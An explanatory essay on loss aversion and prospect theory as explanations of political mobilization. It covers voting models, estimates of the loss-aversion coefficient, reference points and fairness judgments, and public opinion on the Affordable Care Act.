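# Loss Aversion and Threat as Drivers of Political Mobilization

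## What it means to say that losses mobilize more than gains

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Psychologists developed the idea to explain how people choose between gambles, but political scientists and campaigners now use it to explain mobilization, the step from holding an opinion to acting on it by voting, writing, giving money, joining, protesting or striking. They claim that people fight harder to keep what they have than to win something of equal worth. They use this to explain why retirees write to their representatives about a benefit cut but not about a possible increase of equal value, why neighbors fill a hearing room to stop a building, and why the removal of a right draws larger crowds than a proposal to create one.

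The claim that losses mobilize more than gains needs evidence that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and separate evidence that this difference leads them to act. Most of the famous experiments test only the first part. If both parts were true, old programs would survive partly because their recipients fight harder to keep them than the people who would gain from a replacement fight to get it. Reformers would start most contests at a disadvantage, and organizers would do better to warn of losses than to promise gains.

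### Prospect theory and the value function

Economists long modeled risky choices with expected utility theory, in which people care about their final wealth. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued that people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a state of affairs called the reference point.

Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds and could choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In this group, 84 percent chose the sure 500. They asked another 68 people to imagine that they had received 2,000 pounds and had to choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. This time 69 percent chose the gamble. Both groups faced the same final outcomes, either 1,500 pounds for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, and only the starting point differed. The questions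 were hypothetical and the respondents were students and university faculty, though the sums were large next to a median family income of about 3,000 pounds a month.

From such choices Kahneman and Tversky drew a value function, a curve that assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss. It flattens as the amounts grow, so that the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and it falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on it. They had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose, over three one-hour sessions, between gambles and sure amounts of money, and the median estimates gave this function:

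v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

A gain of $100 then has a value of about 57.5, and a loss of $100 a value of about −129.5. The units are arbitrary. The ratio between the two values, 2.25, is the loss-aversion coefficient (λ), which measures how many times as much a loss weighs as an equal gain. A λ of 1 means they weigh the same. In a simpler question from the same experiment, the students named the prize they would need to accept a bet with an even chance of winning it or losing $100. The median was $202, which gives a similar ratio of about 2. Later estimates of λ range from about 1 to about 2, depending on the method.

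Because of the exponent, a loss of $200 has a value of about −238, less than twice the value of a $100 loss, so each further dollar hurts a little less. In the theory, this is why people take risks to avoid losses. In the 1979 experiments, 92 percent of 95 respondents preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. By the same reasoning, someone who regards a benefit cut as settled might accept risks in protesting it that they would never accept for a benefit increase.

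### Four things that go by the name of loss

Suppose a retiree receives $1,000 a month from the state. If the government cuts the payment to $900, she has suffered a loss. If a bill before the legislature would cut it to $900, she faces a threat, the prospect that things will get worse unless someone acts. (Its counterpart is an opportunity, the prospect that things will get better if someone acts.) The difference matters for politics because she can still try to prevent a threatened cut, but after the cut she can only try to get the money back.

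Now suppose the legislature considers raising the payment to $1,100 but does not pass the bill. She is again $100 a month short of what she might have had, though nobody has taken anything from her. This is a forgone gain, a benefit a person could have had but did not get. It equals the cut in dollars, but it may count as zero on the value function because she is still at her reference point.

A campaigner who wants the increase may then write to tell her that she will "lose" $100 a month unless she calls her representative. The letter puts a loss frame on a forgone gain. A loss frame describes a choice by what may be lost, and a gain frame describes the same choice by what may be won. The wording does not change her income, and it may or may not move her reference point. If she had already counted on the $1,100, the failure of the bill could feel like a cut even without the letter. Kahneman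 and Tversky give the example of an unexpected tax deduction from a paycheck, which people experience as a loss rather than a smaller gain.

Several field studies, none of them about politics, suggest that these distinctions matter in practice. *Loss aversion*, a reference article from the Behavioral Scientist, describes Tatiana Homonoff's study of grocery shoppers in Montgomery County, Maryland, which began charging 5 cents for each disposable bag in 2012. The share of customers who used at least one such bag fell by 42 percentage points, from 82 percent, relative to stores elsewhere. Some stores already paid customers 5 cents for each reusable bag they brought, so shoppers without one missed out on the same amount. In those stores 82 percent used disposable bags, against 84 percent in stores with no incentive, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat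 overstates the effect of loss aversion, because 98 percent of surveyed shoppers knew of the charge and only 52 percent knew of the bonus. People may also take a public charge as a sign that their community disapproves of the bags.

Wording had a much smaller effect in a Chinese electronics factory, where Tanjim Hossain and John List described the same weekly bonus to some workers as a reward and to others as a provisional payment they could lose. The threat of loss raised team productivity by about 1 percent beyond the effect of the bonus. In Chicago Heights, Illinois, researchers changed more than the wording. They paid some teachers $4,000 in advance and took back whatever their students' results did not earn. Math scores rose by 0.234 standard deviations in the first year, but the incentive had no effect in the second. A result about money people already hold therefore does not carry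 over to a leaflet that uses the word "lose".

### Why a heavier loss does not by itself produce action

Political action faces a collective action problem. People benefit from their group's success whether or not they help, so many do not help. If the retirees defeat the cut, those who stayed home keep their $1,000 just as those who marched do.

The standard way to put this in numbers is the calculus of voting. Sanders, in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, credits its basic form to the economist Anthony Downs:

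R = PB − C

R is the reward from voting, B is the difference in benefits that the voter expects from the two parties, P is the probability that the voter's ballot decides the election, and C is the cost of voting in time and trouble. P is tiny. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) found that one of every 89,000 votes in US congressional elections, and one of every 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. The working-paper version, which used 16,577 congressional and 40,036 state returns, gave a congressional figure of one in 100,000.

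With that figure and $1,000 at stake, the expected benefit of the retiree's vote is $1,000 divided by 100,000, or 1 cent. If the $1,000 is a loss to avoid and she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the benefit is 2.25 cents. If voting takes half an hour and she values her time at a modest $10 an hour, it costs her $5, more than 200 times the loss-averse benefit. For loss aversion to close the gap, λ would have to be 500. Even a ready-stamped card to her representative that takes one minute costs her about 17 cents. Protest is worse, since it can bring injury, arrest or the loss of a job, and one more person in the crowd changes almost nothing. *The Ethical Voter* concludes that no rational egoist should bother to vote, however much he cares about the outcome.

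People in prospect theory's experiments overweight small probabilities, but this does not seem to raise the value of the retiree's vote to $5. In 1979, 72 percent of 72 respondents preferred a one-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 5. But if we extend the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 down to one in 100,000, her vote is worth far below $5, at about 80 cents when she is avoiding a loss and 89 cents when she is seeking a gain, so the loss no longer has an advantage. The extension is also unreliable, because the curve fits well only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them altogether.

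The 1979 paper raises a further difficulty. A vote or a letter to a legislator lowers the chance of a loss without removing it, and people seem reluctant to buy that kind of protection. Kahneman and Tversky described to 95 Stanford students an insurance policy that cost half the usual premium and had a 50 percent chance of covering any damage. The students were told to assume that full insurance was barely worth its price. Expected utility theory implies that they should have wanted the half-price policy, but 80 percent declined it. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same structure in many kinds of protective action, such as buying a burglar alarm.

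Something else, then, has to carry the loss into action. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, added a term for it:

R = PB − C + D

D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen, which a voter gets whether or not the vote decides anything. A D worth $6 is enough to get the retiree to vote. The addition drew an obvious complaint, acknowledged in a 2006 retrospective on the paper, that a theory that explains any act by the satisfaction of performing it may have made rationality a tautology. The complaint is fair, and the remedy is to specify in advance what makes D rise or fall.

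The claim about losses depends on this question. Civic duty by itself cannot make losses more mobilizing than gains, since a dutiful citizen votes either way. Anger might, if losses produce more of it. *Emotions and Political Unrest* (Passarelli and Tabellini 2017) models protest as an emotional reaction to unfair treatment. In an article from Bocconi University, Passarelli explained that a purely rational citizen would protest to signal a preference, while the people in the model protest to show frustration at not receiving what they think they are entitled to. If frustration grows with the size of the felt loss, then loss aversion enters the equation through D, which is not divided by 100,000. *Rethinking Political Participation* similarly argues that the leading theories cannot easily accommodate high stakes and mostly ignore anger and fear, although the signs at the Women's March after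 Donald Trump's election expressed a great deal of anger.

Organizers are the other possible cause. They can lower C by sending the stamped card or hiring the bus, and they can raise D by making participation sociable and absence noticeable. They can also persuade people that action works, a belief scholars call efficacy. None of this depends on loss aversion, but it could produce the pattern that people attribute to loss aversion if those who stand to lose are easier to find and bring together than those who stand to gain.

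*The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (Bergstrand 2014) provides the most direct evidence that losses increase the emotional term. In its experiment, participants judged grievances that involved a loss more immoral, unjust and important than those that involved a gain. They also felt stronger emotions about the losses and said they were more willing to engage in activism. However, they only had to state their willingness, without bearing C, the term that separates willingness from taking part.

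### What a fair test must hold equal

The historical record is hard to interpret because real losses and gains usually differ in more than their sign. One difference is how much each person has at stake. A cut of $100 a month for one million people and an increase of $10 a month for ten million involve the same total, but each loser has ten times as much at stake as each winner, and would have more reason to act even without loss aversion (λ = 1).

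A benefit that already arrives every month is also more certain than a promised one, which may never come. Kahneman and Tversky found that people give extra weight to outcomes they consider certain, whether gains or losses. In one experiment, 80 percent of 95 respondents preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but when the chances fell to 25 percent for 3,000 and 20 percent for 4,000, 65 percent chose the larger prize. A citizen who defends an existing program and ignores a proposed one may be responding to certainty alone.

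Losses also tend to be more visible, as the bag charge was. Finally, the losers are often better organized. Current recipients of a pension know who they are, and an association may already have their addresses, whereas no such list exists for the people who would benefit from a proposed program, and many of them do not know that they would qualify.

A fair test would therefore compare a loss and a gain that are the same size per person, equally certain and equally well known, and that affect groups with the same capacity to organize. It would count actions as well as opinions. Laboratory experiments can control the size, certainty and publicity of losses and gains, but they can seldom observe political action. Studies of actual campaigns can observe it but seldom find losses and gains that match so closely, so no single study is likely to settle the matter.

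### From reference point to action

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat developed a useful model of how harm leads to complaint, without reference to loss aversion. The model starts with injuries that the injured person has not noticed. Some people come to perceive the injury (naming), some of those hold another party responsible (blaming), and some of those demand a remedy (claiming). Each stage is subjective and unstable, and cases can stop at any of them.

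Political losses follow a longer version of the same path. A person needs a reference point above the new state of affairs, or there is no loss. The person must then feel the loss, which may not happen if the change is small or gradual, and must blame someone for it. In Passarelli and Tabellini's model, people accept a lower standard of living when the government has less room to choose, so the same cut causes less unrest if it looks unavoidable. People who blame someone for a loss feel emotions that favor action, such as anger, while people who blame no one may feel only worry or resignation. Organizations then tell people what to do and make it easier to do, and only after that do people vote, write letters or march.

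Loss aversion acts most directly on the early part of this sequence, by making a felt loss weigh more. In Almeida's (2019) account of social movements, threats play a similar role by sharpening existing grievances or creating new ones, while opportunities signal that acting now is more likely to put old wrongs right. Even a heavy loss can fail to mobilize people if they cannot see who caused it. A forgone gain may not start the sequence at all unless someone has first persuaded people that what they missed was already theirs.

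## How strong loss aversion is, and how it shapes policy preferences

The claim that losses drive political behavior depends in part on the size of the loss-aversion coefficient (λ). Researchers have estimated λ in several ways, and the estimates differ enough to change what the theory implies about voters.

### How researchers measure λ

One common method uses mixed gambles, bets that can bring either a gain or a loss. A researcher offers an even chance of winning an amount G or losing an amount L, and raises G until the person accepts. If the value of money rises in proportion to the amount, λ is simply G/L. If the value function curves, and we leave aside how people weigh probabilities, then

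λ = (G/L)^α

where α is the exponent of the function. The students who wanted a $202 prize before they would risk $100 therefore had a λ of 2.02 on the first assumption, but of about 1.86 with the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

Experimenters can also fix the amounts and vary the odds. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, offered participants a bet that paid $3 with probability p and otherwise cost them $3.50, and looked for the p at which they began to prefer the bet to nothing. With these amounts, someone with a λ of 1 should switch at about 54 percent and someone with a λ of 2 at 70 percent.

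Another method compares selling prices with buying prices. Researchers give some participants a mug and ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it (willingness to accept), then ask people without a mug for the highest price they would pay (willingness to pay). The owner faces a loss and the buyer a gain, so the ratio of the two prices measures λ. If gaining the mug is worth $4 to everyone and λ is 2, owners ask for $8 and buyers offer $4. But if buyers also feel the money they hand over as a loss, they offer only $2, and the ratio is 4 instead of 2. Some owners may also keep the mug out of inertia, without feeling any great loss.

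### What the estimates are

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of estimates, with 607 from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, reported between 1992 and 2017. The mean loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of study design were associated with substantially different estimates.

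Earlier meta-analyses gave lower figures. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), a blog post, compares two of them with the new one. Neumann and Böckenholt estimated 1.49 with a basic model and 1.73 with a fuller one, using 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of bets with gains and losses. At 1.31, an increase of $131 a month would weigh as much as a cut of $100. At 1.955, it would take an increase of almost $196.

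People also differ in how loss averse they are, which an average does not show. Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,524 participants in all. In one, 500 people recruited through a laboratory in San Diego said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at a fixed rate, such as 20 cents a row, and at an uncertain rate with the same average, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. Someone who dislikes the low rate more than they enjoy the high one should offer to do less under the uncertain rate. Participants were loss averse on average, but about a quarter were gain-seeking, meaning they weighed gains more heavily than losses (λ below 1).

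Studies of students may overstate how common loss aversion is among voters. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite work by Chapman and others that found gain-seeking behavior in 22 percent of participants across mostly earlier laboratory studies, but in up to 59 percent of the general population. Gain seeking is stable over time and related to gambling and stock-market investment. If the higher figure is right, a campaign that relies on loss aversion alone could fail to move much of its audience.

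### What replications and critics dispute

The strongest support for prospect theory as a whole comes from a replication of the 1979 experiments. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94 percent of the items, although some effects were weaker than in 1979. So did 12 of Kahneman and Tversky's 13 contrasts, which are pairs of questions that expected utility theory requires people to answer consistently.

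This is impressive, but it is not a replication of λ. Ruggeri and colleagues list six departures from expected utility theory that the contrasts show, including the extra weight people give to certainty and the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, but loss aversion is not one of them. The replication is good evidence that people judge outcomes from a reference point, but it provides little evidence of how much steeper the curve is for losses.

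Critics have focused on that steepness. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins discusses an article by David Gal and Derek Rucker and mentions a separate analysis by Eldad Yechiam of how the 1979 paper assumed loss aversion. Collins allows that responses to risky bets may be better evidence than the rest, but even there he sees an effect that depends on the status quo in a given choice and on whether the stakes are material, rather than a general principle. A pension cut involves material stakes and a clear status quo, so his objection applies less to it than to small or abstract losses.

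### Political choices in the laboratory and at the polls

In *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, Quattrone and Tversky (1988) tested prospect theory with choices between candidates and questions about referendums. Their respondents avoided risk when they stood to gain, sought it when they stood to lose, and were more sensitive to losses than to gains. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of unsigned graduate student notes whose curator does not vouch for their accuracy, the respondents were Stanford and Berkeley undergraduates and the questions were hypothetical.

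One example is an election in a country whose economy is a little stagnant but still does better than those of comparable countries. The incumbent would continue present policies, while the challenger proposes riskier ones. Some economists expect the challenger's policies to bring growth and others expect decline, so the expected result is the same as under the incumbent. Voters who compare themselves with poorer neighbors see the present as a gain that the challenger might turn into a loss, so they stay with the incumbent. If the neighbors were richer, voters would already see the present as a loss and find the challenger's gamble attractive. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that incumbents have an advantage in normal conditions and that challengers may have one in bad times.

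People who feel they are already losing may prefer a risky change to a certain disappointment, so loss aversion does not always favor the status quo. Some of the paper's effects came from ratios rather than losses. Respondents saw 10 percent unemployment as twice as bad as 5 percent, but 90 percent employment as much the same as 95 percent.

Election results are similarly lopsided. Lockwood and Rockey (2020), in *Negative Voters?*, compared votes for US state governors with the change in each county's unemployment rate over the two years before the election. The incumbent party's expected vote share was markedly lower where unemployment had risen, but little or no higher where it had fallen. They also cite Nannestad and Paldam's finding that support for the Danish government was about three times as sensitive to a worsening economy as to an improving one.

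Voters who expect improvement could produce that ratio without any loss aversion, so it does not necessarily imply a λ of 3. *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change* reports experiments in which people responded unevenly to equal improvements and deteriorations in unemployment and school class sizes, apparently because they expected policy to improve things and judged the results by that standard. Suppose voters expect unemployment to fall by half a point. If it falls by a full point, they are half a point better off than expected, and if it rises by a full point, they are one and a half points worse off. Even with a λ of 1, they would respond three times as strongly to the rise.

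### Why loss-averse voters keep the status quo

*Loss Aversion in Politics* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2019) adds loss aversion to a standard model of elections. Each policy brings every voter benefits and costs. More public spending, for example, increases both, and voters differ in how much they value the benefits. Without loss aversion, each voter wants spending to rise until another dollar would bring them no more benefit than cost.

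With loss aversion, the direction of the change matters. A voter who considers an increase counts the extra cost as a loss and multiplies it by λ. A voter who considers a cut counts the missing benefit as a loss and multiplies that by λ. (Alesina and Passarelli write the multiplier as 1 + λ, but the meaning is the same.) The voter therefore wants to keep the present policy whenever

1/λ ≤ (extra benefit ÷ extra cost) ≤ λ

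A voter who values a program's extra benefits at $150 would support paying another $100 in tax for them if she weighed losses and gains equally. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (a λ of 2), the $100 counts as $200 and she opposes the increase. If the increase were already in force, she would also oppose repealing it, because she would save $100 but lose benefits that weigh as much as $300. With the same λ, anyone who values the benefits at between $50 and $200 would oppose both the increase and its repeal.

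Candidates in the model compete for the median voter, the one in the middle of the range of preferences. If that voter is inside the band, tastes can shift a good deal without changing policy. In the example, the median valuation would have to pass $200 before spending rose. When policy does change, it changes by less than it would without loss aversion, and where it ends up depends on where it started. These results depend heavily on the size of λ, which is disputed. At 1.31, the band shrinks to between $76 and $131, and the voter who values the benefits at $150 now supports the increase. A gain-seeking voter has no band. With a λ of 0.8 and benefits worth exactly $100, such a voter prefers either an increase or a cut to no change.

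Alesina and Passarelli use the model to explain why reforms can become popular after they pass. When Congress approved the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, in 2010, many polls found that more Americans opposed than supported it. By January 2017, when its repeal had become likely, a majority favored it for the first time, and in October 2018 the polls averaged 50.0 percent in favor and 40.4 percent against. The voter in the example shifts the same way without any change in her tastes. But people may also have learned from experience that the law was better than they had feared, and we can't separate the two explanations with polls alone.

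The band depends on the assumption that voters count benefits and costs separately. A voter who first subtracted the $100 from the $150 would see only a $50 gain, and λ would not affect the choice. Lockwood and Rockey point out that the status quo then could not affect anyone's preferred policy. The assumption is plausible when a tax is visible and its benefits are diffuse, but weaker when the same bill delivers both to the same people.

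Inertia would also keep policies in place. If any change imposed the same fixed burden on voters, some would prefer the existing policy and the rest would prefer to move all the way to the policy they liked best, whereas loss-averse voters who want change prefer to stop short of that point. Vetoes and filibusters can also preserve a policy, regardless of how voters feel. In a version of the model with several periods, a loss today deters younger voters less because they have longer to enjoy a new policy once they are used to it, so older societies should be more attached to existing programs.

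### Why incumbents move less than challengers

Lockwood and Rockey study how loss aversion affects parties that care about policy as well as winning. In their model, voters judge parties by their platforms and competence, and when the parties choose their platforms, nobody knows how competent the challenger will seem. A party that moves away from the median voter toward its own ideal gets a policy it likes better if it wins, but becomes less likely to win.

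The voter's reference point is the policy the incumbent party won with last time. If a platform is further from the median voter than that policy, the voter counts the difference as a loss, and each further step lowers the party's chance of winning λ times as fast. Over a range of starting points, parties gain by moving out as far as the existing policy but not beyond it, so both stop at that distance, on opposite sides of the median voter. In the simplest version, where dissatisfaction rises in proportion to distance, the range runs

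from 1/(4λρ) − M/2 to 1/(4ρ) − M/2

Here ρ measures how strongly the median voter responds to policy, and M is the value of holding office. With the illustrative values ρ = 0.2, M = 1 and λ = 2, and the parties' ideal policies at −1 and 1, both parties stand as far from the median voter as the existing policy does, provided that distance is between 0.125 and 0.75. If the challenger wins, policy still moves to the same distance on the other side of the median voter.

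Suppose that a right-wing incumbent has a policy at 0.5, the left-wing challenger offers −0.5, and the preferences of the median voter and both parties shift right by 0.1. Without loss aversion, both platforms would move by 0.1. With it, the incumbent keeps its policy, which is now only 0.4 from the median voter and still within the range. The challenger has to be equally close on the other side, at −0.3, and so moves by 0.2, twice the shift in opinion. Neither loss aversion about competence nor an incumbent's ordinary advantage in reputation produces this difference.

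Lockwood and Rockey tested the prediction on elections to the US House of Representatives from 1980 to 2012. They measured changes in opinion by the change in a district's Democratic vote share from one presidential election to the next. They used estimates of candidates' positions based on campaign donations, which cover losers as well as winners. Their preferred analysis compares the same candidate across elections and has 7,723 observations. In it, a shift in opinion of one standard deviation moved challengers by about 0.10 standard deviations and incumbents by about 0.03, though their text gives 0.15 and 0.05, a similar ratio. The difference between challengers and incumbents was significant only at the 10 percent level. A comparison within districts and parties, with 10,650 observations, gave a smaller difference that was significant at the 5 percent level.

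The movements were small for everyone, and the test was indirect because no accepted measure of voters' loss aversion about policy exists. Lockwood and Rockey do not claim that theirs is the only explanation. An interest group whose views have not shifted might hold the incumbent in place. Donors may also keep giving to incumbents who have changed position, in which case estimates from donations would make incumbents look more rigid than they are.

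### Preferences without effort

In Lockwood and Rockey's model, everyone votes and voting takes no effort. Alesina and Passarelli also count voters' preferences without modeling the effort of acting on them. The voter who would lose benefits that weigh as much as $300 and a neighbor who barely opposes the repeal would each add one vote to the majority for keeping the program, but the models don't explain why either would attend a hearing or join a march.

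Quattrone and Tversky offered an explanation of why people vote that does not involve losses. According to Wikisum, they described a "voter's illusion", in which people treat their own choice as a sign of what others like them will do. Someone who thinks "if I don't vote, people like me won't vote either" greatly overestimates what one ballot can achieve. In the calculus of voting, this raises the perceived value of P, the chance of deciding the election, equally for a voter who hopes for a new benefit and one who fears losing an old one.

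## Reference points: what people count as already theirs

In both models of elections, voters measure gains and losses against existing policy. Voters may instead compare their situation with what they were led to expect, what their neighbors get, or what they think is fair. The same event can then be a loss for one person and no change for another.

### Where a person counts from

The simplest candidate for the reference point is what a person has now, which Kahneman and Tversky used when they told respondents how much money they had just received. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, argued for expectations instead. In their model, the reference point is the rational beliefs a person recently held about the outcomes she would get. These beliefs must be consistent with what she would then choose to do, which rules out wishful thinking.

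Suppose the retiree's $100 raise fails in the legislature. On the 1992 value function, the failure has a value of 0 if her reference point is her present pay and −129.5 if she had counted on the raise. If she thought the raise had an even chance, she compares the result with both possibilities and gives each comparison half the weight.

| What she counted on | Raise passes | Raise fails | Difference |
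|---|---|---|---|
| Present pay | 57.5 | 0 | 57.5 |
| An even chance of the raise | 28.8 | −64.7 | 93.5 |
| The raise for certain | 0 | −129.5 | 129.5 |

The last column shows how much the outcome matters to her. It more than doubles as she comes to expect the raise, though the bill is the same. Kőszegi and Rabin also include the value of the money itself, which does not depend on expectations and is not in the table. Even so, organizers have a reason to persuade supporters that a gain is almost certain. The same arithmetic explains why people may be angrier when an improvement stalls than if it had never begun.

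A partial success can also feel like a failure. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, gives the example of a 5 percent pay raise for someone who expected 10 percent. For the retiree, a $50 raise counts as 31.3 if she expected nothing and as −70.4 if she expected $100.

Other people's pay can also serve as the reference point, and so can a sense of what is fair. These overlap only partly with expectations. People often expect what others get and think it fair, but someone who has never expected equal pay may still feel she is owed it.

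### What people think they are owed

The best evidence on fairness comes from telephone surveys of adults in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, described an imaginary firm's conduct and asked whether it was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. When one question described a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, 82 percent of 107 respondents called this unfair.

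Other questions came in pairs, with each version put to a separate group of about 100 to 130 people. The two versions had similar financial effects but differed in what they seemed to take from people.

| What the firm does | Judged unfair |
|---|---|
| A profitable company cuts pay 7 percent amid high unemployment and no inflation | 62% |
| The same company raises pay 5 percent when inflation is 12 percent | 22% |
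| A company whose business has stopped growing cuts wages 10 percent for a year | 61% |
| The company instead drops a 10 percent annual bonus for the year | 20% |
| A dealer prices a scarce car $200 above list price | 71% |
| A dealer who sold the car at $200 below list price now charges list price | 42% |

In the first pair of scenarios, workers lose about 7 percent of their buying power in one version and about 6 percent in the other. Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference in how people judge the two versions by what people treat as a loss. A pay cut puts workers below their reference wage, whereas a raise smaller than inflation still looks like a gain. A lost bonus looks like a gain that has ended. This finding matters most for politics because it implies that people will forgive a government for withholding an increase when they would condemn it for a cut of the same size.

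The reference point belongs to a person rather than to a job. One survey question described a photocopying shop that had paid an employee $9 an hour for six months, when similar workers were now available for $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83 percent of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, only 27 percent did.

Under the rule Kahneman and colleagues call dual entitlement, workers and customers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. In their survey, 77 percent of respondents objected to a 5 percent wage cut by a company that was making money, but only 32 percent objected when the company was losing money. A finance minister who blames a cut on an empty treasury appeals to the same rule.

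People answering a telephone survey have no money at stake, but some people will pay to punish unfairness. In a separate experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, students could split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly or $12 evenly with one who had not. About three-quarters chose the fair stranger and gave up $1 each. Their only gain was the satisfaction of the act, which resembles the D term in the calculus of voting. Giving up a dollar is a much smaller sacrifice than spending a day at a protest.

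### Why people prefer what they already have

Ownership can set a reference point within minutes, as the mug experiments suggest. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for owners asking more for a thing than buyers would pay. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) contrasts this effect with a basic idea in economics that when people can bargain freely, goods end up with those who value them most, whoever had them first. If owning a thing makes a person value it more, who has it first affects who ends up with it. By the same reasoning, a group that already has a parking space, a tax break or a quiet street may resist giving it up for a sum it would never have paid to get it.

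Status quo bias is the wider tendency to stay with the present arrangement. Alesina and Passarelli's band of voters who want no change in spending is one example, and loss aversion can have the same effect on private choices. Suppose two health plans differ only in that one has lower fees and the other has more doctors, and everyone values each advantage at $50 a month. With a λ of 2, members of each plan will refuse to switch. Inertia, or trust in the plan they know, might also keep some members where they are.

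### Gains that never come to mind

People may not think of a forgone gain at all. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was "not buy", 75 percent said yes, compared with 55 percent when the alternative was described as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, which is the same thing. In a version with real money, students who had just earned $10 chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 one. The share who took the cheaper mug rose from 40 to 60 percent when its description mentioned the $6.01 they would have left.

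In another experiment, MBA students chose between stereos at $700 and $1,000, and 59 percent chose the cheaper one. When the description of the expensive stereo said they would "spend $300 more", the share was 51 percent, not significantly different. When the description of the cheaper one said it would leave them $300, the share was 82 percent. The reminder of the money left over changed their choices, so an opponent of a new stadium might do better to name the clinics the money could build than to repeat the stadium's price.

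The effect is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments with 14,005 observations and found an effect about a quarter to a half as large as those in the original studies. Without the original studies, the effect is smaller still, equivalent to raising support for an option from 50 percent to about 57. The effect also extends to public decisions. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, put members of the Swedish public and health care experts in the role of policy makers. Reminding them of the alternatives made them six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a health program.

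Participants in these experiments know they are making a choice. Citizens who would have benefited from a program that nobody proposed are not prompted to consider it, so they have even less reason to feel that anything is missing.

### How reference points move

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people come to accept almost any stable state of affairs, at least in the sense that they stop thinking of alternatives. Terms that seem unfair at first can become the standard for judging later terms because they are normal rather than because they are just. People therefore adapt to losses as well as gains, accepting a lower wage as normal just as they come to see a new benefit as theirs.

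It is harder to say how long this takes. Most respondents thought the photocopying employee had a claim to $9 after six months, but Kahneman and colleagues did not vary the period. If recent expectations set the reference point, it can shift before people's circumstances change, so people who have known for years that a benefit will end may feel little when it does. Not every new benefit becomes an entitlement. In 1989 Congress repealed an expansion of Medicare, the health program for older Americans, a year after passing it, under pressure from the people it was meant to help.

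Some declines are so slow that people's reference point falls too. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in 1995 as shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured decline only from there. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues later interviewed fishers of different ages in Mexico's Gulf of California. Older fishers named far more species and fishing grounds as depleted than younger ones did, and few young fishers knew that large fish had once been common.

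However much the older fishers had adapted, they still remembered the earlier state. The loss went unnoticed mainly because people who had never seen that state replaced those who had, much as the shop's new employee had no claim to the old one's wage. The interviews therefore support the idea of adaptation better for generations than for individuals.

### The Affordable Care Act and the threat of repeal

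The Affordable Care Act is a useful case for studying how people's reference points respond to a new policy. Its main benefits, subsidized insurance and wider access to Medicaid (the public program for people on low incomes), had begun by 2014 but did not quickly make the law popular. Approval in Gallup polls stayed between 37 and 48 percent until 2017, and *Unraveling from Within?* judged the law's political foundations still shaky five years after it passed. Early beneficiaries often credited the law with better access to care, but their overall opinion of it depended on their party and their trust in government.

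After the 2016 elections gave Republicans the presidency and both houses of Congress, repeal of the Affordable Care Act became a real possibility. The House voted for it in 2017, and the Senate came within one vote of removing critical parts of the law. Gallup found that approval of the law was 42 percent in November 2016, 55 percent in April 2017, 53 percent in July and, after the attempt had failed, 50 percent in November (Washington Times, 2017). The loss account predicts this pattern, in which approval rose 13 points in five months and then partly declined once the danger had eased.

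In the longer series, West Health-Gallup's *Approve/Disapprove of 2010 Affordable Care Act*, approval was 47 percent in 2019, the same as in 2012. It had fallen to 37 percent in 2014, after the law's insurance website failed at its launch, so part of the later rise may have been a recovery from that drop.

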